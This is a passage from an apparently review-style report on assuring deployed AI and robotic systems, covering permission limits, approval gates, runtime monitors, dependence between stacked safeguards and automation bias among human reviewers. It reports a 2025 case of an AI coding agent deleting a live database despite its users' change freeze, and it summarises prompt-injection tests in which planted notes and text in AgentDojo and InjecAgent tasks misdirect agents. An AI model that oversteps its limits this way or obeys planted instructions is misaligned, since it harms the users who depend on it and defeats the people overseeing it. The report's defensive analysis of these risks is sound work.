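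The company left the agent's weakness in place and added an independent authorisation service on the server, which checks every refund regardless of what the agent has written. Reviewers from outside the development team then forced 60 over-limit attempts, and none succeeded. This lowered the upper bound on the success rate of such attempts to 6%. The reviewers also checked that legitimate requests still worked.

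Planted notes could still deceive the agent as often as before. If at most 38% of such notes lead to an over-limit request and at most 6% of those requests go through, at most about 2.3% of the notes would end in a wrongful refund. This assumes that the forced attempts resemble those of a deceived agent. Without forcing, the testers would have needed about 400 planted notes to obtain 60 over-limit requests, at a rate of 3 in 20.

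A wrongful refund is a moderate and partly reversible harm in Srivastava's classification, so rule 5 does not strictly require a proven control against it. The rule would require one for the agent's access to customer accounts, because nobody can undo the disclosure of private data. A second control on the server limits each query to the logged-in customer, and none of 60 forced attempts got past it.

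Once both controls are in place, the 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets can begin, with people still approving refunds. The permission ends early if even one over-limit refund is completed, if a drill fails, or if there is a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service. He says that a general release would need a far lower limit than 10%. He invented all the counts, so the example shows how to apply the rule but is not evidence that the rule prevents harm.

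### Properties that nobody can measure reliably

These calculations assume that testers can agree on what they have seen, but for some properties they cannot. Eide and Holt measure agreement between testers with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For properties critical to safety or dignity, they require the lower confidence bound of kappa to be at least 0.80. If agreement is too low, the robot no longer has to demonstrate the property, which instead becomes a requirement on how people operate the robot. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a framework for checking robots after deployment, extends this rule beyond healthcare.

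Their example is a wheelchair-transfer robot's ability to preserve the patient's dignity. In a hypothetical trial, two evaluators reach a kappa of 0.58, with a lower bound of 0.41. The robot then needs no certificate for dignity, but its operator must write dignity policies, set standards for staff behaviour, have a person supervise this aspect of every transfer and provide a way to report concerns.

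This is a sensible response to a property that matters but is hard to score, though it is less strict than the rest of the method. Eide and Holt do not ask for evidence that supervision preserves anyone's dignity, so the supervision would not yet count as a safeguard under Srivastava's rules. The rule also applies to any property. Evaluators agreed that System X was poor at detecting falls, and it was refused. If they had disagreed, fall detection could have become an operating requirement, and the robot might have been deployed under supervision. A developer with a weak robot could therefore benefit from a vague test. Requiring proof that the operating controls work would remove much of that advantage.

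### Failures that remain outside compensation

Safeguards cannot compensate for violating some prohibitions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) withholds approval from any system that breaks a legal prohibition, materially infringes fundamental rights, is clearly discriminatory in use, or gives people no independent way to have errors corrected. It compares systems by weighted scores only after they pass this screening.

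However, whether a safeguard can compensate for a failure depends on how the prohibition is worded. "No unauthorised refund is completed" forbids an outcome, which a check on the server can help prevent. Srivastava can therefore allow the pilot while this prohibition is still unresolved. A ban on storing patients' video without consent forbids the act itself, so no safeguard can make a system comply if it must store such video to work.

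Safeguards also cannot compensate for a failure that could cause irreversible harm unless there is a proven barrier against that harm. This applies even if the expected harm is small, because a low average does not rule out a disaster. A safeguard that misses 1% of failures has a 63% chance of missing at least one out of a hundred. For every severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires at least one stress scenario, such as a common cause that defeats several safeguards at once, regardless of how favourable the average is.

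A safeguard cannot compensate for missing evidence about itself or for a defective record. Saparning checks that all the required evidence is present and valid before he calculates any score. If any is missing or invalid, he refuses the system or leaves the decision to a person. Zabolotnii treats a gate with an unknown result as a failed gate, and a missing record as an operational fault that later paperwork cannot repair.

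Missing evidence about the component is less of an obstacle, because the organisation can assume that the component always fails. Even if every planted note deceived the refund agent, the authorisation service would still allow at most 6% of the resulting attempts to succeed. This reasoning fails if nobody has tested the service, or if the record does not show which version was tested.

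## Reducing autonomy and narrowing use

An organisation that cannot improve a component can still restrict it. It can remove permissions, require a person's approval for some actions, cap the component's speed or the amount of money it handles, keep it away from certain places or people, or use it less often. Most of these restrictions can make each use safer, but using the component less often does not.

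### What each restriction changes

Over n uses, the expected harm from one kind of failure is n times the expected harm per use:

E[total harm] = n · Pr(F) · Pr(H | F) · E[S | H, F].

A restriction can lower n, the probability of failure, the probability of harm given failure, or severity.

| Restriction | What it mainly changes | What can enforce it outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a permission | Probability of harm given failure | A gateway that blocks the action |
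| Approval for irreversible actions | Probability of harm given failure | A service that carries out only approved actions |
| Cap on transaction size | Severity | The payment service |
| Cap on speed | Severity, and often both other factors | A speed limiter in the drive |
| Excluding places | Probability of failure, sometimes severity | A fence, or a positioning system that works without the model |
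| Excluding user groups | Probability of failure, sometimes severity | Access control, if records show who belongs to the group |
| Limiting the number of uses | Only n | A counter that blocks further use |

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), the source of Srivastava's three factors, assumes that the degree of automation affects only the harmful share of failures. Under that assumption, a team could measure the failure rate once and reuse it for every degree of autonomy. But Srivastava and Sah concede that a more automated system may handle more decisions and therefore encounter more unusual cases. Srivastava drops the assumption. In his hypothetical comparison, a limit check has already reduced an agent's expected harm to 0.028 per session. Cutting the agent's authority as well reduces it to 0.009, because all three factors fall: the failure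 rate from 4% to 3%, the harmful share of failures from 1% to 0.5%, and the average cost from 70 to 60.

A restriction has to hold even when the model errs, so something other than the model should enforce it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test in which four language models managed their own use of tools. Carefully crafted attacks succeeded in about 91% of cases with one type of agent and 79% with another. Instructions are a weak substitute for enforcement. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, but they still permitted 78% of such operations.

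The same problem can arise with a physical machine. A rule that the warehouse truck must slow down near people relies on the detector whose reliability is in doubt, whereas a speed limiter on the truck works regardless of the detector's output.

### Degrees of autonomy

A component's degree of autonomy is what it may do without a person.

| Degree | What the component may do | Example: the warehouse truck |
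|---|---|---|
| Advise | Present information or suggest an action, and leave the action to a person | A driver steers, and the detector sounds a warning |
| Act after approval | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves | The truck waits at each aisle until a worker lets it in |
| Act within limits | Act alone inside boundaries that a person set beforehand | The truck drives alone in marked aisles, below a set speed |
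| Act freely | Choose and carry out any action its equipment allows | The truck plans its own routes through the whole site |

Published scales of autonomy divide the levels slightly differently. Adelard has no separate level for approval because it classes suggestions that need an operator's acceptance as advice. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding what an AI agent may do, has five levels, and even the highest limits what the agent may do. The level only summarises the actual permission, which is a list of allowed actions, accounts, tools and sums of money. One agent may have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. For example, a banking assistant might look up balances on its own but need approval to make payments.

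A component with less autonomy is easier to assess. If it controls a single valve, engineers can list the main ways it can go wrong, such as setting the flow too high or too low. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system could take. Without such a list, a monitor could only react once the system had reached an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses without safety significance or to systems with external bounds, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

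Even a component that only gives advice can cause harm. An operator may act on a wrong suggestion, and Adelard warns that an omission can be much harder to notice than a false statement. Limiting a component to advice therefore helps only if the person who receives the advice has the time, knowledge and other information to catch its errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing how much autonomy to allow for each action in software security. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether someone can undo it, how quickly it must happen, whether it can be checked independently, and whether an attacker can influence its inputs. An action may run autonomously only if it is harmless, quickly reversible and easy to check, and attackers cannot influence its inputs. If it could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, a person must approve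 it, provided there is time for an informed review.

Some decisions, such as whether the truck should brake, leave no time to ask a worker. For these, Ghanem proposes that a person define in advance which reversible actions the machine may take without waiting for approval. If an action outside those limits cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it. Braking fits this rule well because the truck can start again afterwards. Driving on does not fit, since it could cause a collision that nobody can undo, so a person has to decide beforehand where and how fast the truck may drive. The proposal is conceptual, and Ghanem reports no experiment with it.

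### Removing permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish between the setting in which an AI system works, its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those affordances). For example, an email account is an affordance, and the system may have permission to read messages but not send them. They recommend first asking whether the task needs the affordance, then considering every action the affordance makes possible, and then granting only the permissions the task requires.

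*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies this principle to each action of an AI agent. In the paper's banking example, the agent has no standing permission to send money. When the agent proposes a payment, a program outside the model checks the request against a fixed policy. If the request passes, the program issues a signed permit that works once and expires after 30 seconds.

The policy requires the agent to hold a valid permit to look up the balance and to state an allowed purpose. A deceived model can state an acceptable purpose for a fraudulent payment, so the program also checks where the recipient's name came from. The program refuses the payment if the name appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read, but the payment can go ahead if the user asked to pay that recipient.

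Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured the effect with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of test tasks that contain text planted to misdirect an agent. They ran each test with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without permits | Successful attacks with permits | Drop in completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
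| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

This is good evidence that limits outside the model can stop many harmful actions, although each figure comes from a single run. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the users' tasks before the test runs began. An organisation that cannot foresee its agent's work as well should expect more gaps in the policy or more refusals of legitimate requests.

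Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy did not protect a particular value or mark its source as untrusted. Others aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on its tools cannot prevent. Removing permissions restricts what a component does, so it gives little protection if the component's words alone can cause the harm.

### Requiring approval for irreversible actions

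An approval requirement must specify which actions it covers. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. The organisation then chooses a class, and a person must approve any action in that class or a later one.

Whether an action needs human approval can change. Ghanem would let a program cut a computer off from the network without approval if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a person must approve each case. Building reliable restoration can therefore replace approval, and it may take less work than approving each case if the action is frequent.

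Cuneo and colleagues describe how approval could work in a fictional bank:

1. The assistant prepares a payment but has no credentials to make it.
2. The client sees the payee, amount, currency and date in the bank's own interface, not in the assistant's summary.
3. The client's approval covers exactly those details and expires after a set time.
4. The payment service compares the approved details with the payment it is about to make, and refuses if anything has changed.
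5. If the connection fails after the payment has gone through, the bank checks what happened before anyone tries again, so that the client does not pay twice.

These steps ensure that the bank makes only payments the client has approved, but the client may still miss a wrong payee, and people often approve what a machine proposes. Requiring approval lowers the probability of harm only by the share of errors that the client catches in time.

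### Capping speed or transaction size

The warehouse operator could cap the truck's speed. Suppose the truck takes 0.5 seconds to react to a detection and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance in metres at speed v is

d = 0.5v + v²/2.

At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 3 metres to stop, 1 to react and 2 to brake. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs about 0.4 metres. It also has one-sixteenth of the energy, which makes a collision less severe, but a truck that weighs several tons can still crush someone against a rack.

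The lower speed may also reduce misses, since a report that comes too late for the truck to stop counts as a miss. If a worker steps into view 6 metres ahead, the detector has 1.5 seconds to report them at the higher speed and more than 11 seconds at the lower one. But the extra time will not help if the detector fails to recognise a crouching worker at all, and the operator cannot assume that the two misses in the test were late reports. To claim a lower miss rate, the operator has to repeat the test at the lower speed, or at least examine recordings of the two misses.

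A cap on transaction size limits the loss from one wrong payment, but not the total loss if the component can repeat it. An agent limited to 500 dollars per payment can still lose 50,000 dollars in a hundred payments. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want the permission to cover the sequence of actions and the total sum at risk, as well as each action.

Losses from repeated actions can add up quickly. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah calculate that a five-minute halt mechanism, together with human approval for unusual orders, would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, but they assume that only 15% of failures would then have led to harm. A simpler estimate without that assumption is that a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $49 million, if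 the firm lost money at a steady rate of almost $10 million a minute. On either estimate, a limit on the total loss would have had to take effect within minutes.

### Excluding places or user groups

A component's failure rate depends on its inputs, so keeping it away from difficult ones can lower the rate without changing the model. Suppose the operator ran 1,500 of the 2,000 trials in the main aisles and 500 in the loading bay, where sunlight comes through the doors, and both misses happened in the bay. The operator could fence off the bay and let the truck drive only in the aisles.

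With the bay excluded, the detector has no misses in 1,500 aisle trials, which lowers the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.0031 to 0.0020, still twice the limit. The new bound is also too optimistic, because the operator chose which area to exclude after seeing where the misses were. Even if the detector were equally reliable everywhere, both misses would fall in the bay about one time in sixteen. Someone who also compares shifts, lighting and clothing will probably find some division with no misses on one side. The glare is a plausible reason to exclude the bay, but only new trials in the aisles can show how reliable the detector is there.

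The operator could similarly exclude groups of people, for example by putting a locked door on the aisles and admitting only trained workers in reflective vests. This might reduce misses if the detector recognises the vests easily, and might reduce the harm from each miss if trained workers know to step aside. Enforcing the rule doesn't depend on the detector, but someone has to check the vests.

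Such a rule is much harder to enforce where there is no record to identify the group or barrier to keep it out. A bank can exclude business customers from a payment assistant because it knows which accounts are theirs. Nothing comparable keeps children away from a delivery robot on a public pavement, and if the robot relies on its camera to recognise them, the restriction fails whenever the camera misses a child. Exclusion can also be unfair. If a detector often misses people in wheelchairs, keeping them out of the warehouse protects them from the truck, but they may lose their jobs.

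### Limiting the number of uses

If the truck meets people 40 times every day, the upper bound of 0.0031 misses per encounter means at most about 46 misses a year. Reducing this to 4 encounters a day lowers the limit to about 5. The reduction is worth having, but the truck is still as likely as before to miss a worker in any given encounter.

A limit on volume is most useful against a harm that must not happen even once. At the upper bound, cutting encounters from 40 a day to 4 lowers the chance of at least one miss in 30 days from about 98% to about 31%. If a miss would usually cause a serious injury, 31% is still far too high, so the operator would also need a restriction that protects people in each encounter.

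A test by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao shows the same weakness in software. When they limited only the number of an agent's tool calls and how long its permission lasted, eight calls went through before the allowance ran out. Such limits cannot distinguish legitimate calls from those an attacker induced. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and let the agent finish its task.

### What restrictions cost

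The most obvious drawback of a restriction is lost benefit, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how well the restriction fits the work. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 78% of ordinary tasks under the permits. With Progent, an older system in which the model writes the policy for each task, it completed 68%, because the policies often blocked legitimate values that the model had not predicted. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that isolating an agent's tools reduced task success by up to 34%, while task success under the paper's own access rules matched that of the unprotected agent.

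An agent also needs a way to continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that restricts where an agent may send information and suggests permitted alternatives when it blocks an action. In a test on multistep office tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 35% of the tasks without one of the features that help it recover, and 56.5% without the other. All these measurements concern software permissions, so an operator cannot use them to estimate what a speed cap or a closed loading bay would achieve at a particular site.

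Srivastava and Sah describe the trade-off as a cost to minimise:

total cost = cost of running the system + cost of oversight + expected harm.

More automation lowers the first two and raises the third. The best degree of automation is the point at which a little more would add as much expected harm as it saves in other costs. However, the risk at that point may still exceed the organisation's limit. The model also counts only harm from the automated system's failures, not harm caused by people who take over its work, so it may make restriction look safer than it is.

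Suppose the operator limits the truck to 4 encounters a day and gives the rest of its work, including the other 36 daily encounters, to forklift drivers. If the drivers fail to notice 1 person in 1,000 in time, they will miss about 13 people a year. The truck would have missed between about 2 and 41 people in the same encounters, based on the lower and upper bounds on its miss rate. The restriction may therefore prevent as many as 28 misses a year or cause as many as 11 extra ones. Srivastava recommends measuring harm against a stated alternative, which here is the forklift drivers, so the operator needs to know their record before deciding.

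A restriction can also create new hazards. If a driverless car may not operate in heavy rain, it needs a safe way to end the journey when the rain begins. Stopping in its lane would comply with the restriction, but another vehicle could hit it from behind. The slower truck would take four times as long to cross a junction, and impatient workers might squeeze past it. Restrictions can also conflict with each other. In one of the policies that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao examined, an agent could never obtain permission to delete a customer's record, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another rule prohibited. A similar conflict in an emergency function could be dangerous. Cuneo and colleagues want teams to justify the delay, cost, complexity and possible faults of every control they add.

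Finally, the people burdened by the limits will press to loosen them. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more permissions and to use them where more is at stake. In the warehouse, the pressure might begin after a month without incident, but restricted use produces evidence slowly. At 4 encounters a day, a truck with a miss rate at the upper bound still has a 69% chance of getting through 30 days without a miss.

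Cuneo and colleagues let an organisation narrow or suspend a permission as a protective response, but require a new decision before it expands one. Ghanem wants each expansion recorded under the name of the person who made it. In the warehouse, the shift manager who is behind schedule should therefore not be able to change the speed limiter.

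## Monitoring, human review and fallback

Even a tightly restricted component will sometimes fail, and a second mechanism can then keep the failure from causing harm. This mechanism might be a runtime monitor (a program that checks the component while it works), an independent sensor, a human reviewer or a simpler function that takes over. Each helps only if the failure is detected early enough and there is a safe way to respond.

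### What each mechanism has to do

| Mechanism | What it must detect | How fast | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Conditions or outputs outside what the tests covered, such as a very dark image | Before the output takes effect | It blocks the output or starts the fallback |
| Independent sensor | The hazard itself, such as an obstacle in the truck's path | While the truck can still stop | It applies the brakes through its own circuit |
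| Human reviewer | A wrong output, such as an acid label read as bleach | Before the drum reaches its bay | The reviewer corrects or refuses the output |
| Fallback function | Nothing, because another mechanism starts it | Before the gap in protection becomes dangerous | It stops the system safely or does the task in a simpler way |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build a monitor from separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. On the warehouse truck, an environmental guard might check the light level, and a health guard might check that the camera is delivering fresh images. Neither check would fail if the detector missed a crouching worker in a clear, well-lit image. To catch that error, the operator needs a different kind of sensor, such as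 a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything ahead.

The choice of mechanism often depends on the time available. If a worker steps out 6 metres ahead of a truck at full speed, a supervisor watching video from several trucks is unlikely to react within the 1.5 seconds available. In the chemical store, a worker has minutes to check a drum's label before the drum reaches its bay. In the warehouse, people can still set the scanner's thresholds beforehand and study the recordings afterwards.

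A fallback also needs enough capacity to handle many failures at once. The store's workers can read labels by hand if the program fails on one drum, but a supplier's new label design might make it fail on a whole delivery. Srivastava warns that such a burst can exhaust the people who respond to failures, even if monitoring lowers the average loss. Those people may also be out of practice, since they seldom have to step in when the automation is reliable. Ghanem therefore wants organisations to schedule regular practice without the machine.

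Sometimes the fallback is a way to undo the damage. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes declared by its users. The data was recovered from a stored snapshot. A warehouse worker's crushed leg can't be undone in this way, so the truck's safeguard has to act before the collision.

### Detected, acted on in time, contained

Srivastava describes a safeguard's performance with three probabilities:

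d = Pr(detected | failure)

t = Pr(action in time | failure, detected)

c = Pr(contained | failure, detected, action in time)

The probability that all three steps succeed for a given failure is d × t × c. The steps need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For example, a supervisor who notices every miss, but always two seconds too late, has d = 1 and t = 0, so the probability of all three steps succeeding is 0.

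Suppose the operator fits the truck with a laser scanner and a separate brake circuit. The scanner registers 90% of the people the detector misses, 80% of those signals come early enough, and the truck then stops short of the person in 90% of cases. Together they catch

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65% of the misses. The tests could not exclude a miss rate of 0.0031, and the scanner reduces this to about 0.0011, still above the limit of 0.001. To reach the limit, it would have to catch about 68%. None of the three figures looks alarming, yet together they fall short. Raising the share of timely signals from 80% to 85% would be enough, and a lower speed cap might achieve that without any change to the scanner.

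The step from caught failures to prevented harm requires more assumptions. Srivastava writes it as

Pr(H | F, with safeguard) = (1 − d × t × c) · Pr(H | F, without safeguard),

where F is the failure and H the harm. He calls this a model, and it holds only under five conditions.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the truck |
|---|---|
| The safeguard does not change how often the component fails or how severe the harm is | The operator raises the speed because the truck now has a scanner |
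| A contained failure causes no harm | A sudden stop throws the load onto someone |
| An uncontained failure is as likely to cause harm as failures were before | The scanner mostly catches people who would have stepped aside anyway |
| All the figures describe the same failures and conditions, and the original harm figure includes no detection or containment | The harm figure already includes the effect of a bumper switch, and the operator counts the switch again |
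| Containment comes before the harm | The truck stops only after touching the worker |

The third assumption can be wrong in either direction. The formula understates the truck's remaining risk if the scanner mainly catches harmless misses, and overstates it if the scanner mainly catches dangerous ones.

Uncertainty in the three probabilities also compounds quickly. In a hypothetical example, Srivastava puts d between 0.7 and 0.9, and both t and c between 0.6 and 0.8. The safeguard might then catch anything from 25% to 58% of failures. Testing the whole chain at once is often simpler. The operator could disconnect the detector from the brakes, put a dummy in the truck's path 100 times and count how often the truck stops short of it. To show with 95% confidence that the scanner catches at least 68% of failures, the truck would have to stop in time in at least 77 of the 100 trials.

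The detector's bound and the scanner's bound could each be wrong, so two bounds with 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence. If the operator wants 95% for the pair, it can calculate each bound at 97.5%. The detector's upper bound then rises to 0.0036, and the scanner has to catch about 72% of the detector's misses.

As with the refund agent, forcing failures saves many trials, but forced misses may not resemble real ones. The detector's real misses may occur mostly in glare or with crouching people. The operator should reproduce those conditions so that the test measures how well the scanner performs when the detector is likely to miss someone.

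What happens to a case after detection can matter as much as the detection rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. An AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and people correct 80% of the flagged errors, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. In one version, only unflagged cases remain eligible for ordinary review, which catches some of the errors the AI missed. A failed correction does more damage in that version than a missed flag, because the flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards. Flagging a case can therefore weaken protection if it removes the case from a second check.

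### Why stacked safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

The operator might hope to close the gap by adding more safeguards. Multiplying their failure rates gives the right answer only if they fail independently. Without evidence of that, Srivastava uses the general bounds

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ Pr(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂),

which allow anything from 0 to 10% for the earlier pair of controls, with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

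Controls can fail together without any direct connection, simply because some situations are hard for both. Suppose that 10% of encounters happen in dim light, where the first control fails 55% of the time and the second 65%. In good light, they fail 5% and 15% of the time. Their overall failure rates are still 0.1 and 0.2. But even if they are independent within each kind of light, they fail together in 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 = 4.25% of encounters, more than twice the 2% that multiplication suggests. Ghanem expresses the difference as a covariance, following work on software reliability from the 1980s:

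Pr(both fail) = E[a(x)] · E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)),

where a(x) and b(x) are the two controls' chances of failing in situation x. If they tend to struggle in the same situations, the covariance is positive.

Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence as a ratio. For the truck, it would be the scanner's miss rate among people the detector has missed, divided by its miss rate among people in general. If the scanner misses 10% of the first group and 4% of the second, the ratio is 2.5; if the misses were independent, it would be 1. An operator who used the 4% from the scanner's data sheet would overstate its value as a backup. A second camera would probably have a higher ratio than a laser, because glare could blind both cameras.

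Experiments with AI systems show that adding checks usually helps, but less than it would if the checks failed independently. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. Letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models, a vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Both experiments were reported in preprints.

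Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several language models and two commercial tools look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, so the systems together may also have flagged a lot of correct material.

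Such checkers seem to share a weakness in detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including more votes and different prompts, made the models good enough to use on single notes. When safeguards share a weakness, adding a different kind of check is likely to help more than adding another of the same kind.

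### What earns credit

Srivastava counts a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works, and grades safeguards on four levels of assurance, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What it requires | The truck's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists and is on record | The scanner is on the truck and in its documentation |
| Designed | Reviewers confirm that it works outside the model, cannot be bypassed by the model and fails safely | It has its own brake circuit, and the truck stops if the scanner loses power |
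| Observed | Its measured performance under challenge meets limits set beforehand | The truck stops in time in at least 77 of 100 forced misses |
| Verified | An independent party has checked the measurements | A separate safety department or an outside laboratory has confirmed the result |

A scanner that caught 65 of 100 forced misses would remain at the second level, however well it was designed. If the harm could be severe or irreversible, Srivastava requires at least the third level and expects the fourth. A team that tests its own control cannot get beyond the third level. Like the rest of his method, the levels are untested, but they prevent an organisation from treating the purchase of a control as evidence of protection.

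Comparing test results with the control on and off shows how much the control reduces harm. In an invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The harmful share falls from 30% to 1.25%, an apparent reduction of 96%. A cautious comparison divides the upper bound on the share with the control by the lower bound on the share without it. This gives 0.41, so the evidence supports a reduction of only 59%. The tests must be the same except for the control, or something else may explain the difference.

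Srivastava also does not count human review as a control until someone has tested it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test should measure how many errors the reviewers catch, how often they approve recommendations known to be wrong, how often they reject correct ones and whether they respond in time. Measuring wrongful rejections matters because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every error. If the reviewers cannot stop or reverse an action, the claim that they protect anyone fails without further testing.

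Planted errors are necessary because real ones may be too rare. The chemical store's program misread 5 of 10,000 labels, so a worker who checks 200 drums a day would see a real misread about once every ten working days. Collecting 60 of them would take about 120,000 drums. The planted misreads should involve the kinds of label that mislead the program, such as torn ones, and the worker should not be able to tell planted misreads from real ones.

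The same method works for automated checkers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that a program for finding mistakes in scientific papers caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 67% of those in formulas to 54% of those in cross-references. In a separate sample, researchers confirmed 263 of the program's 316 warnings, or 83%. An organisation that relied on such a checker mainly for cross-references should therefore assume a detection rate below the overall figure.

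### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It makes reviewers less likely to detect failures, and recent experiments in medicine show that the effect can be large.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a trial with physicians in Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. This group scored 73.3% on average, while the group with error-free recommendations scored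 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

Citations can make reviewers less likely to reject a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without a language model and 82.6% with one. When the model's advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made them more likely to adopt correct advice. A team that adds citations to help its reviewers may therefore improve their average results but make them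 less likely to catch the model's errors.

An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
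|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because their denominators include cases where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in only 12 cases, or 0.2%, while AI assistance corrected 477 mistaken diagnoses. This is good evidence for using that system, but most of the readings confirmed a correct diagnosis, so the 0.2% does not show how often pathologists catch the AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. To credit a reviewer as a safeguard,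 an organisation needs to know what share of the AI's wrong outputs the reviewer catches.

Automation bias also varies with the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four. The four without it all had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

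These experiments mostly test whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, acknowledges that it leaves out the other form of automation bias, where people overlook something because the system has not reported it. The truck's detector creates this risk because it gives no warning when it misses someone, so a supervisor who waits for alarms would have nothing to review.

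### Whether a human in the loop is a formality

These results support the common objection that human reviewers merely approve what the machine proposes. This objection matters because many organisations depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* summarises a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

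The objection is a good reason to give untested review no credit, but some reviewers do catch most errors. *For the record*, a survey of speech-recognition tools in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Better design can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians reviewed ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the physicians also saw information about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

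Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The store's worker would read the label before the screen showed the program's reading. This makes it harder for the worker to simply agree with the program, but the worker has to read every label, so the program saves less labour. Ghanem also expects that when the volume is high, carefully checking a sample would catch more errors than approving every action, provided that the machine's unchecked actions are limited and reversible. No one has yet directly tested either proposal in the way he describes.

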